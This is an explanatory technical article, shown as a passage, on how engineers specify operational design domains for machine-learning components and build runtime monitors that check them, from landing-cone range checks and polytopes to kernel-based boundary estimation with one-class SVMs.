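# Detecting when an AI system has left its specified operating domain

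## What a domain monitor has to decide

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which engineers have designed a system, or one AI component inside it, to work. A driverless shuttle's ODD might be mapped streets, daylight and speeds below 30 km/h. Developers test the system under those conditions, and their safety evidence applies only to them. Conditions can change during operation, so engineers add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the AI component's inputs, internal states or outputs and can reject them or raise an alarm.

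*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a camera-based runway detector for landing aircraft as its test case. The detector is a neural network that takes one image from the approach and draws a box around the runway. A later step computes the aircraft's position from the runway's position in the image. The ODD that a monitor has to check has four conditions: the runway has its distinctive markings, it is fully visible, the weather is clear and it is daylight, and the aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway. The cone is a set of ranges, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the track, a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and a roll of at most 10 degrees to either side.

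Suppose the aircraft's camera delivers four images, each "outside the domain" in a different sense. The first was taken five nautical miles out. The second shows a properly marked runway in terrain unlike any in the training images. The third is far brighter than any training image. The fourth looks ordinary, but the network draws its box beside the runway.

### Three regions of the input space

The ODD is a matter of specification. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, distinguishes in its 2024 guidance on machine learning between the operational domain of a whole system and the ODD of the AI component inside it. The component needs the more detailed description, because that description governs which data the developers collect and which data the monitor later checks. An ODD in this sense lists operating parameters with their ranges and distribution, and it records where the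 permitted range of one parameter depends on the value of another. The list can be incomplete. EASA reserves the word "novelty" for an input that satisfies every listed parameter and should still have counted as outside, because the list lacked a parameter. A camera knocked slightly out of focus would be such a case for the runway detector, since none of its four conditions concerns the state of the camera. (These definitions may still change: EASA took comments on a proposed new issue of the guidance until August 12, 2026.)

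The training distribution is the statistical pattern of inputs from which the training data came, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from it. This definition does not give a clear boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took photographs that an image classifier handled well and brightened them step by step. The classifier still named about 80% of them correctly at a brightness factor of 2, but fewer than 40% at a factor of 4. The definition does not determine at which step the images left the distribution. Guérin and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that even ordinary test images fall outside the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest convex region that contains every training image. Strictly, then, only the training images are indisputably in-distribution. By convention,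 researchers count the held-out test images as in-distribution too and choose some other set to stand for OOD.

The model scope is the set of inputs on which one particular model gives acceptable answers. Guérin and colleagues write it as

D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where X is the set of all possible inputs, f is the model, and Ω is an oracle that returns the right answer for every input. The subscript matters: retrain the network, and the scope changes even if the ODD and the training data stay the same. For a detector that draws boxes, someone also has to define "right". Dario and colleagues divide the area that the predicted and the true box share by the area that the two cover together, and they require at least 0.7, where 0.5 is customary. One missed runway or one spurious box makes the answer for the whole image wrong. A looser tolerance would give the same network a larger scope.

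Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) use the term "out-of-model-scope" differently in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They apply it to an input when the model's internal representation lacks the features the model relies on to locate the runway. Their definition depends on how the model arrives at its answer, whereas Guérin and colleagues define scope by the answer alone.

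These regions overlap a good deal, but an input can lie inside the ODD and be rare or absent in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads and a European sign so rare that very few training images show it. (A Chinese sign would lie outside that detector's ODD.) Similarly, the runway detector's training images show only 22 runways, while its ODD includes every runway with the right markings. Training data can also lie outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues found that only about 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images in LARD, a collection of runway approaches, lay inside the landing cone, and they removed the rest before training.

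A classifier can get familiar inputs wrong. In the brightness experiment, the model misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of alarm thresholds, notes that classifiers are rarely perfect even on their own training data. A monitor that only compares new inputs with the training data will miss these errors.

A model can also give correct answers on unfamiliar inputs. At the strongest brightness setting, the classifier still labelled a washed-out cat as a cat, so rejecting that image would discard a correct answer.

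Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the model scope. They consider OOD detection a proxy that assumes what a network has learned is equivalent to what its training data contain, and unnecessary when researchers can use labelled data to check directly which answers were wrong. This rule is hard to fault for scoring monitors in the laboratory, but it does not make the ODD redundant. The safety evidence gives no reason to expect a right answer on inputs outside the ODD, and Dario and colleagues hold that such inputs should never reach the model.

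During a landing, a monitor also has no ground truth to check against. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) contrast perception with the systems for which computer scientists first developed runtime checks, where software can read the system's state and compare it with a rule. A perception system has no independent record of whether an object is really there, so a monitor has to infer errors from indirect signs: disagreement with another sensor, outputs that violate the laws of physics, outputs that jump from frame to frame, or unusual activity inside the network. Cheng and colleagues add that developers of complex systems often leave the ODD partly unwritten, so that only the collected data specifies it in full. In those cases, the ODD is hard to distinguish from the training distribution.

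### Same content, new look; or new content

Under covariate shift, the same content looks different. Hodge and colleagues define it as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs x, while p(y|x), the distribution of labels y for a given input, stays fixed. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Other causes include a blurred camera, a vibrating, worn sensor mount, more fog than the designers allowed for, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain. A software fault can also cause it, such as when a module that expects Celsius receives Fahrenheit.

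In a semantic shift, the inputs contain new content or the labels take on new meanings. The simplest case is a kind of object the model has no label for. The definition of a label can also change while the inputs stay the same, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift. For the runway detector, sensor noise would be a covariate shift, while a row of construction vehicles parked across the threshold would be a semantic shift.

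The distinction affects how much is lost by rejecting an input. After a covariate shift, a right answer still exists and the model may well find it, as with the washed-out cat. When a classifier of cats and dogs receives a frog, none of its possible answers is right, so such an input always lies outside the model scope. The border between the two shifts is not sharp, because a strong enough distortion destroys the content along with the look. Guérin and colleagues ask whether the most heavily brightened dog in their set should still be labelled "dog". Some changes also cause both shifts at once. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that has to take a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its route is closed.

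Neither shift is the same as leaving the ODD. Fog is a covariate shift that violates the runway detector's fair-weather condition. A faint colour cast from a replacement camera is also a covariate shift, but no condition in that ODD rules it out.

### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can read signals before the model runs, inside the model while it runs, or from its output. EASA's guidance, as Valentin and colleagues summarise it, lists all three as monitoring targets. Dario and colleagues also sort monitors by where they read signals. Their ODD monitor comes first and needs more than the image. It takes position from a GPS-like sensor and attitude from inertial sensors, and compares these values with the ranges of the landing cone. They define an OOD monitor as one that also works before the model, using the image and any accompanying data. They call any monitor that reads the network's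 internal activations or its output an out-of-model-scope monitor.

That last choice departs from common usage, because many detectors published as "OOD" detectors read internal activations or output scores. Dario and colleagues reason that an odd pattern inside the network may come from a strange input or from a misreading of an ordinary one, and that the monitor cannot distinguish the two. This ambiguity is a problem for an engineer trying to find the cause of an alarm, but it hardly matters for deciding whether to use the answer on the current frame.

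A monitor's position also determines what it can take into account. A monitor placed before the model can reject an image without running the network, but it has no information on how well that particular network handles unusual images. One placed after the output can check the answer itself, for instance whether the box has a plausible size and position for a runway, or whether a detected object vanishes from one frame to the next. Checks across frames take time. At ten frames a second, the rate in a driving example by Cheng and colleagues, each extra frame adds a tenth of a second during which the car keeps moving.

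Hodge and colleagues make a related distinction based on how engineers build the detector. A filter is part of the model and uses its features, which saves computation but makes the detector's quality depend on the model's. A wrapper is a second algorithm around the model. It gives a more independent judgement, but engineers must also build, run and assure it.

### Scores, alarms and two kinds of error

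A rule such as "at most 3 nautical miles from the runway" gives a yes or no directly. Most other monitors compute a single score for how strange or how well supported the current input is, and raise an alarm if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Which side is wrong depends on the method. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that is high for well-supported conditions and accepts everything at or above the threshold. If the score measures distance from the training data, the monitor raises the alarm when the score is too high.

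A monitor can make two kinds of error at any threshold. In a false alarm, it rejects an input it should have accepted, and the aircraft loses a correct position estimate during landing. In a false acceptance, it accepts an input it should have rejected, and the position calculation uses a wrong box. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false alarms. What counts as an error also depends on the region the monitor guards. Rejecting the washed-out cat is a success when evaluated against the training distribution but a false alarm when evaluated against the model scope.

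The usual statistical names for these errors are ambiguous because papers differ on which result counts as positive. Guérin and colleagues and Dario and colleagues count rejection as positive, while Christensen and colleagues count membership of the ODD as positive. A "false positive" is therefore a needless rejection under the first convention, which is a nuisance, but a failure to detect that the system is outside its ODD under the second, which is a hazard.

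| What happened | Plain name | If "positive" means reject | If "positive" means inside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor rejected an acceptable input | False alarm | False positive | False negative |
| The monitor accepted an unacceptable input | False acceptance | False negative | False positive |

The split also doesn't reliably follow a paper's subject. Valentin and colleagues study a monitor for a neural network, and their positive class is acceptable images, those with the runway in frame. Dario and colleagues also use "false positive" for an error by the runway detector itself, when it draws a box that matches no runway.

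One common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), avoids the confusion because it describes the score before anyone has chosen a threshold. It is the probability that the score correctly ranks a random input the monitor should reject against a random input it should accept, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Valentin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 for telling images with a runway from images without one, so the score ranks about 96 of 100 such pairs correctly. AUROC does not give the number of false alarms on an actual flight, which depends on the threshold.

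Precision and recall describe a monitor at a fixed threshold, and both depend on which class is called "positive". If "positive" means reject, precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of unacceptable inputs that raised an alarm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are unacceptable, and a monitor rejects 100 images, 40 of them rightly. Its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. If "positive" instead means inside the domain, the same decisions give a precision of 99% and a recall of 94%, because the monitor accepted 900 images, 890 of them rightly, out of 950 that it should have accepted.

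Precision also depends on how common the unacceptable inputs are. If only 5 of the 1,000 images are unacceptable and the monitor errs at the same rates as before, it catches 4 of the 5 and raises about 63 false alarms. Only 6% of its alarms are then justified, although recall is still 80% and AUROC is unchanged.

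## Turning a specified domain into conditions a machine can check

The runway detector's ODD states four conditions in ordinary language, but software cannot directly evaluate a phrase like "no adverse weather". Engineers first have to list the parameters behind the conditions and give each a permitted range. They then write down how the parameters constrain each other, decide which sensor measures each one, and compile the result into a check that runs during operation.

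### Parameters and the relations between them

The list is usually a taxonomy, a hierarchy that sorts operating conditions into classes. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) starts from three classes common in road-vehicle standards: scenery (anything fixed in space, such as a runway), environment (weather, but also radio links) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the aircraft itself). For an AI component, it adds a class for values that come from other parts of the system. The taxonomy becomes a table in which each row gives an attribute, its values, its unit, and whether the domain includes or excludes those values. Two further columns record the expected distribution of the values and, where possible, the sensor that supplies them. If an attribute is missing from the table, the developers are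 assuming that it does not affect the system, and they have to validate that assumption separately.

An "included" value in this table means the system works at that value in combination with all the other included values. But some combinations are impossible or unsafe even though each value is fine on its own. What engineers here call an ontology adds these relations between parameters to the taxonomy.

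*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI component for take-off. Its domain covers altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound). If the two ranges were independent, they would form a rectangle that includes an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet. No airport has a runway that high, so the real domain is a pentagon with that corner cut off.

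Car makers mostly develop an ODD from driving scenarios. Kaakai and colleagues instead characterise it by the data points a system can meet in operation, which they call a data-centric approach. Nominal points lie in the interior of the domain and outliers lie outside it. An edge case has exactly one parameter at an extreme value, and a corner case has several. A stationary aircraft at 15,000 feet is an "infeasible" corner case, which counts as an outlier.

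The same point can fall into different categories for the model and for the component around it. In the example, the developers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of at least 0 feet. A point at 0 feet and Mach 0.1 is then an edge case for the model but an ordinary interior point for the component. Engineers therefore have to specify which level's limits a monitor enforces.

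The written limits can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a monitor that enforces a limit of Mach 0.4 would reject them. Engineers would then have to work out whether they had excluded these aircraft on purpose or overlooked a requirement.

### Ranges, polytopes and specification languages

A table of ranges for *n* parameters turns into 2*n* comparisons. To include relations between parameters, engineers can write the domain as a convex polytope, a region with flat faces and no dents. If the vector x holds the current parameter values, the polytope is the set of all x for which

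Ax ≤ b

where each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of b, forms one linear inequality. For the take-off example, let M be the Mach number and h the altitude in feet, and suppose that the slanted edge of the pentagon runs from 10,000 feet at Mach 0 to 15,000 feet at Mach 0.2. The inequalities are then:

- −M ≤ 0
- M ≤ 0.4
- −h ≤ 1,300
- h ≤ 15,000
- h − 25,000M ≤ 10,000

The first four conditions restate the table of ranges. The stationary aircraft at 15,000 feet satisfies all four but fails the fifth, because 15,000 is more than 10,000.

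A convex polytope contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it cannot represent a domain with a gap. The runway detector's ODD can have a gap at an airport with parallel runways, because the aircraft has to be inside the landing cone of exactly one runway. Positions where two cones overlap are therefore outside the domain, even though positions on either side of the overlap may be inside. A union of polytopes can represent such a domain, and the monitor accepts a state if at least one of the polytopes contains it. The check is still fast and exact, but writing it requires knowing where to place the faces of each polytope.

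Other formats mainly let engineers store a domain and pass it between tools. The standards body ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a data model with exchange formats for automated driving, on April 3. It can describe both the ODD and the "current operational domain", so software can compare the two. ASAM's concept paper requires the attributes in such a specification to be measurable and verifiable. In a talk reported by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Andreas Richter of Volkswagen called the format "taxonomy-agnostic", meaning that users can bring their own classification.

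A polytope covers the parameter values at a single moment, while a stream specification can also refer to earlier values. In RTLola, a language for real-time monitoring, engineers declare each sensor signal as an input stream and write triggers, conditions that raise an alarm when they become true. An interpreter can run the specification on recorded logs, and a compiler can turn it into C++ or Rust code to run on board.

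### From a text file to an alarm

In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, carried out every step from defining the operational design domain (ODD) to monitoring it at runtime. One of their test cases uses a drone in place of an air taxi, with a camera and a neural network to detect people on the landing spot. The ODD for this case has four ranges: a height of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees of level. These ranges match the conditions under which the team recorded the training data. People look too small in images taken from above 50 m and too big in those taken from below 20 m.

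A domain expert enters the parameters and limits in a graphical tool, which exports them as YAML, a plain-text format for hierarchical data. A Python program then translates every limit in the file into an RTLola trigger. The expert can add warning limits inside the hard ones, for instance at 25 and 45 m. A person still has to match each abstract parameter by hand with the right column in the drone's logs.

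Most of the difficulty is in that step. The ODD gives height above the ground in metres, while the autopilot logs altitude above sea level in millimetres. A drone hovering 30 m above a site that is itself 180 m above sea level would log an altitude of 210,000, and a direct comparison with the upper limit of 50 would raise an alarm throughout the flight. The published triggers fire below 200 and above 230, the original limits plus 180 m. Torens and colleagues also suggest that the specification could treat the first logged altitude as zero. The angles present a less visible problem. One of the two log files they use holds attitude setpoints, the angles the autopilot commands, and the drone's actual roll can differ from the commanded one in a gust.

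A mapping error can also hide a violation. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "inlier" for a point that belongs outside the domain but appears inside it because of a mistake such as a wrong unit. In their example, a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, which is well within the take-off range. They recommend checking the value against an independent source, since it looks normal by itself.

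Torens and colleagues tested their monitor on logs from the drone flights and on simulated Boeing 737 flights in which a script pushed the autopilot's targets beyond the limits. These tests show that the translation works, but not that the chosen limits are right for the neural network.

### The landing cone as a check

Ranges for six parameters define the runway detector's landing cone. The table below gives the ranges that Dario and colleagues use, along with two invented aircraft states.

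| Parameter | Permitted range | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | −3° | −3° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | 1° | 1° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | 3° | 12° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −3° | −3° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | 2° | 2° |
| Decision | | Accept | Reject |

The monitor rejects State B because of its roll alone, even if the runway is clearly visible and the network would have found it.

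This check needs only six independent ranges because the table gives the aircraft's vertical path angle instead of its height. The permitted height would depend on the distance. It would be about 213 to 369 m at 3 nautical miles and about 6 to 10 m at 0.08 nautical miles, assuming that distance and angle refer to the same point on the runway.

This check produced the 64% figure for the LARD training images, since 7,868 of the 12,212 lay inside the cone. The other 4,344 show approaches that the ODD excludes, so they should not be counted as evidence for it. Dario and colleagues used 6,410 of the images inside the cone for training and the remaining 1,458, which show five other runways, for validation. They split the images by runway because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have leaked training data into the validation set.

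The check was also tested on 2,212 synthetic images, and the network made an error on 20.2% of them. Of all the images, the ODD monitor rejected 4.6% on which the network was wrong and 15.9% on which it was right. These figures imply an error rate of about 22% among rejected images and about 20% among accepted ones, so leaving the cone was a very weak sign that this network would fail. The reason to reject those images is that there is no safety evidence outside the cone, but doing so discards many correct position estimates.

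### Checking that tests cover the domain

A range check accepts any combination of values within its limits, even one that nobody has tested. EASA expects developers to show that their test data cover the whole ODD, but prescribes no procedure for this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues propose one in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026). They merge closely related parameters, work out which parameters depend on each other, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide the remaining ranges into bins. Coverage is the share of the remaining bin combinations that contain at least one test point, and they require it to reach 100%.

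Their case study is VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its ODD has five variables: the altitude difference between the two aircraft (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until their closest approach (60 bins) and the previous advisory (nine values). These give 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues reduced the number to 192,000 by fixing the intruding aircraft's vertical speed at one value and leaving out the previous advisory.

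They then used the physics of the encounter. The aircraft can change altitude by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a near collision means an altitude difference of 100 feet or less. If τ seconds remain and the intruder flies level, an encounter can only become dangerous when the altitude difference is at most

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

The limit is 420 feet with six seconds left, and the full 1,500 feet of the ODD with about 26 seconds or more left. Stefani and colleagues also removed encounters in which the two aircraft were moving apart vertically, which reduced the set to 76,416 combinations.

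Their 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered 2,001 of these, or 2.62%. The low figure is unsurprising because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. Before the reduction, the data had covered 6,455 combinations, so the method discarded more than two thirds of them as irrelevant. The useful output is a list of the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

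The reduction is conservative, as Stefani and colleagues describe it, only under certain assumptions. The ODD permits intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. If both aircraft can move vertically, they can close the gap twice as fast, and the limit at six seconds rises from 420 to 740 feet. They note that the formula extends to this case. Removing diverging encounters is harder to defend, because an aircraft that is moving away with 30 seconds left has time to turn back. Full coverage would not show that the system works either, because a bin counts as covered after a single test, even if the system gave the wrong advice in it.

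### Learning to predict an exit

Engineers can also learn the boundary from simulations in which the system succeeds or fails, instead of writing it themselves. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing. TaxiNet uses a camera on the wing to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centreline, and a controller steers by that estimate. The team had no information about the network's training images, so it could not start from them.

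Torfah and colleagues simulated 500 runs with different weather, times of day and starting positions. In general, a monitor of this kind may use only signals that the aircraft can reliably observe in operation, so its designers must exclude all other simulator data. Torfah and colleagues advise against giving the monitor the camera images or the network's own output, because the monitor is used to check whether those can be trusted.

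The team then cut each run into short windows and labelled each window by what happened afterwards. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there. For each window, the team skipped five time steps, looked at the following ten, and labelled the window safe if this requirement held in at least eight of them. The skipped steps are the prediction horizon, which gives the fallback time to act. The team trained a decision tree to predict the label, weighting the training to favour false alarms over missed dangerous situations.

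The first tree used only weather, time of day and starting configuration. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. Even with this monitor, the aircraft left the runway in many simulations near the 1,000-foot markers, where long skid marks covered the centreline. Torfah and colleagues added skid marks as a signal and lengthened the window from one time step to ten. The new monitor handed control to a safe controller after ten steps on skid marks and took it back once the aircraft had passed them. They report example runs but no rates of false alarms or false acceptances, and their safe controller was a simple stand-in for a human pilot. A real aircraft would also need a sensor that can detect skid marks, most obviously a camera.

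*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, gives the formal definition behind this line of work. Let σ be a sequence of observations, d the prediction horizon and φ the safety requirement. Then σ is inside the domain if, for every run of the system that could have produced σ, every continuation by d steps satisfies φ. Because this domain depends on how the system behaves, it is closer to a model scope for the whole system than to an ODD that engineers specify in advance.

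The first monitor could not distinguish a clean runway from one with skid marks. The strict definition would therefore have put both outside the domain, because one of them leads to a failure. A monitor that applied this definition perfectly but had too few signals would reject many safe situations. A decision tree instead follows the majority of its training examples, so it accepts some dangerous situations.

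Cluitmans tested a variation of the method on a simulated car that approaches a parked car. In the simple scenario, the monitor kept collisions rare and raised alarms at a stable rate. In more complex scenarios, the trees overfitted and raised far more alarms than the number of collisions justified.

### Conditions that no sensor measures

The ODD monitor of Dario and colleagues checks only the landing cone, although the ODD has three other conditions. The data for each LARD image include the airport, the runway, the aircraft's position and attitude, and an estimated time of day, but not the weather or lighting. The 64% figure is likewise the share of images inside the cone, with the weather condition unchecked.

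The team also added artificial fog to the test images but left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor would give the same output as for the clear images, even though fog violates the ODD. The network's error rate rose from 20% without fog to 24%, 26% and 29% at three increasing levels of fog.

Sometimes engineers can derive a missing condition from other measurements. Torens and colleagues cite a specification language in which a rule can define "light rain" by droplet size and rain rate, and suggest external weather data as another source. A category such as "cobblestone" is easy to specify but may be hard to distinguish from concrete with a sensor. Torens and colleagues conclude that if no suitable sensor exists, or if the sensor fails during operation, the system cannot determine whether it is inside the ODD and should not use the AI component. By that standard, the runway detector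 could never operate with a monitor that lacks weather data.

This rule only helps with conditions that are on the list. EASA calls a condition that is missing from the list "novelty". Kaakai and colleagues illustrate it with the take-off component, whose domain has no parameter for air temperature. In warmer air than the training data contain, an input of Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet produces the response that would be right for Mach 0.225. The Mach number and altitude are both within their ranges, so the monitor accepts them. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if a monitor could detect such inputs, engineers would already have made the relevant feature a parameter. An output check may catch the error if the response leaves its permitted range. Otherwise, engineers have to find the missing parameter by testing or by analysing data from service.

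Relations between known parameters are also hard to write down completely. Six parameters have 15 pairs and 20 have 190, and relations can also involve three or more parameters. The laws of motion supply an exact formula for VerticalCAS, but no such formula connects cloud cover, the height of the sun and the contrast of runway markings. Stefani and colleagues accept that engineers have to estimate such relations from data. Christensen and colleagues go further and compute the boundary itself from recorded operating conditions.

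## Building a domain boundary from recorded data with kernels

Suppose a driverless shuttle's log contains five speeds at which it operated acceptably: 10, 11, 12, 13 and 20 km/h. Nobody has specified a speed range, and a monitor has to decide whether 11.5, 15 and 20.1 km/h lie inside the domain. A range check from the smallest to the largest record would accept 11.5 and 15 and reject 20.1. Christensen and colleagues instead compute an affinity, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the records support a condition. The affinity is about 0.97 for 11.5 km/h, but only 0.035 for 15 and 0.04 for 20.1.

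The method comes with an open-source tool, autoSAFE, and takes operating parameters such as altitude or vertical speed as input, not images. Statisticians have studied the underlying problem, estimating an unknown region from points drawn from it, for more than half a century. They call it "support estimation", and most parts of autoSAFE have a precedent in that work.

### The gap inside a convex hull

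The simplest boundary is the convex hull of the records. With one parameter, it is an interval, here from 10 to 20 km/h. With two parameters, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017) cites results from the 1990s that, if the true domain is convex, the convex hull is its maximum-likelihood estimate and approaches it at the best possible rate as records are added.

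Real domains are often not convex, as with the overlapping landing cones at an airport with parallel runways. If a domain has a gap, a convex hull around records from both sides also includes the space between them. In an example from Christensen and colleagues, the records lie along a parabola and the hull fills the whole area between its arms. One of their test domains consists of two discs with a radius of 1.5 and centres about 7.1 apart, and about half of the area inside their hull belongs to neither disc. Adding more records from the discs does not help, because the hull still spans the gap.

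One remedy is to cut the empty regions out of the hull using an α-shape, which is roughly what remains after removing every ball of a chosen radius that contains no record. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (2021) bounds an automated vehicle's domain this way, once for following another car (three dimensions) and once for interactions among several vehicles (13 dimensions). The boundary depends on the radius, which an algorithm has to search for.

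### Balls and density levels

In 1980, Devroye and Wise proposed estimating the domain as the union of balls of equal radius, one centered on each record, which requires no hull. For the five speeds and a radius of 0.5 km/h, the estimated domain runs from 9.5 to 13.5 km/h and from 19.5 to 20.5 km/h, leaving out the gap. The result depends heavily on the radius. At 0.4 km/h the monitor would reject 10.5 km/h, and at 3.5 km/h it would accept everything from 6.5 to 23.5 km/h.

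The radius should shrink as records accumulate, or the boundary never becomes sharp, but it must not shrink too fast. In a region with *d* dimensions, *n* evenly spread records lie roughly n^(−1/d) apart, and balls much smaller than that leave holes between them. *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021) reports Devroye and Wise's result that the estimate converges in probability to the true region if the radius goes to zero more slowly than n^(−1/d). Each additional dimension increases the number of records needed to reduce the spacing. With four parameters, reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many records.

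A kernel replaces the hard edge of the ball with a gradual one. It is a function that measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel, is

k(x, x_i) = exp(−(x − x_i)² / (2v))

where x_i is a record and v is the variance. The kernel equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. The square root of v is its width: the value is 0.61 at one width from the record, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

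A kernel density estimate averages the kernels of all records and rescales the result into a probability density. A Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, so the estimated density is positive everywhere and a monitor needs a cut-off. *A Plug-in Approach to Support Estimation* (Cuevas and Fraiman, 1997) estimates the region as the set of points where the density exceeds a small threshold, which is lowered towards zero as data accumulate. The paper proves that this estimate converges to the true region for nearly any distribution on a bounded region, provided the error of the density estimate shrinks faster than the threshold. Convergence is slow if the density fades gradually towards the edge, because the outer parts of the region then contain few records.

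A density is not quite what a domain monitor needs, because it describes how often a condition occurs, and a rare condition can still be inside the domain. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.77 on each of the five speeds, the average kernel value is 0.29 at 10 km/h and 0.20 at 20 km/h. A threshold of 0.25 would therefore reject 20 km/h, even though the shuttle has driven at that speed. If the log held a thousand more records between 10 and 13 km/h, the average at 20 km/h would fall to about 0.001.

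### One-class support vector machines

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, avoid estimating the whole density. They look for a function that is positive on a simple region and negative outside it, such that a new point from the same distribution falls outside with a probability fixed in advance. This became the one-class support vector machine (SVM). It scores a condition by a weighted sum of kernels,

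score(x) = Σ w_i · k(x, x_i)

and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold ρ. The weights add up to 1, and they minimise the sum of w_i · w_j · k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of records. Giving large weights to two neighbouring records makes this sum large, so the weight moves to records with few neighbours, which mostly lie near the edge of the data.

A parameter ν between 0 and 1 limits each weight to at most 1/(νn). Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015) explain in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* that at most a share ν of the training records ends up outside the boundary, and at least a share ν has a positive weight. The monitor has to store only the records with a positive weight, which are called support vectors. At ν = 1 every weight is 1/n, and the score becomes the plain average of kernels from the density estimate.

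For the five speeds, with the same kernel width of 0.77 and ν = 0.2, no weight reaches its limit. The lone record at 20 km/h gets the largest weight, 0.29, while the records at 10 and 13 km/h get 0.23 each and those at 11 and 12 km/h get 0.13 each. All five records score exactly ρ = 0.29, so they lie on the boundary. If ν rises to 0.8, no weight may exceed 0.25, and the record at 20 km/h falls outside the boundary as an outlier.

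With ν = 0.2, the score at 11.5 km/h is 0.27, just below the threshold, so the monitor would reject a speed midway between two recorded ones. The kernel is slightly too narrow for this data. Thomas and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the kernel width, with low widths overfitting and high widths underfitting. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 points from a mixture of Gaussians, no width gave a good approximation of the smallest region containing 95% of the probability when they set ν in the usual way. They propose training with a larger ν and then moving the threshold until the region contains the desired share of held-out data. They choose the width by comparing the volumes of the resulting regions, which requires sampling points uniformly and limits the procedure to about ten dimensions.

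Support vector data description (SVDD), as Chang, Lee and Lin describe it, uses a function φ to map every record into a space with many more dimensions. It then finds a small sphere there that contains most of the mapped records, with a penalty for each one left outside. A new point is an outlier if its image lies outside the sphere. With a Gaussian kernel, SVDD and the one-class SVM are equivalent. The squared distance from φ(x) to the sphere's centre is k(x, x) − 2·Σ w_i · k(x, x_i) plus a constant, and k(x, x) is always 1, so a point is far from the centre when its weighted sum of kernels is low. According to the web page *One-class Classification*, changing the kernel width moves the solution between a kernel density estimate and a plain sphere around the data.

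SVDD can also tighten the boundary using negative examples, which are points known to lie outside it (Tax and Duin, 2004, *Support Vector Data Description*). A later step of autoSAFE uses a similar idea.

### From log records to anchor points

Christensen and colleagues designed autoSAFE with certification in mind. An engineer who repeats the construction on the same records should get the same boundary, whatever order the records arrive in. They reject neural networks for this task because the order of the training samples can affect the result. The steps below follow the current version of their paper, which differs from the January 2026 version mainly in computing the kernel widths from the data.

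The tool first sets aside a random subset of the records, drawn with a documented seed, to choose the membership threshold later. It then removes duplicates from the remaining records and uses them as anchor points, which are the centres of the kernels.

Operating logs often contain duplicates. A shuttle that logs ten times a second and drives at a steady 10 km/h for a minute produces 600 nearly identical records. Duplicates would distort the boundary. If one kernel contributes 0.2 at some nearby condition, ten copies of its anchor would together contribute 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, although the copies contain no new information. Duplicates also have a distance of zero to their nearest neighbour, and autoSAFE derives all its kernel widths from nearest-neighbour distances. If more than half of the records had an exact copy, the median distance would be zero and the formulas would no longer work.

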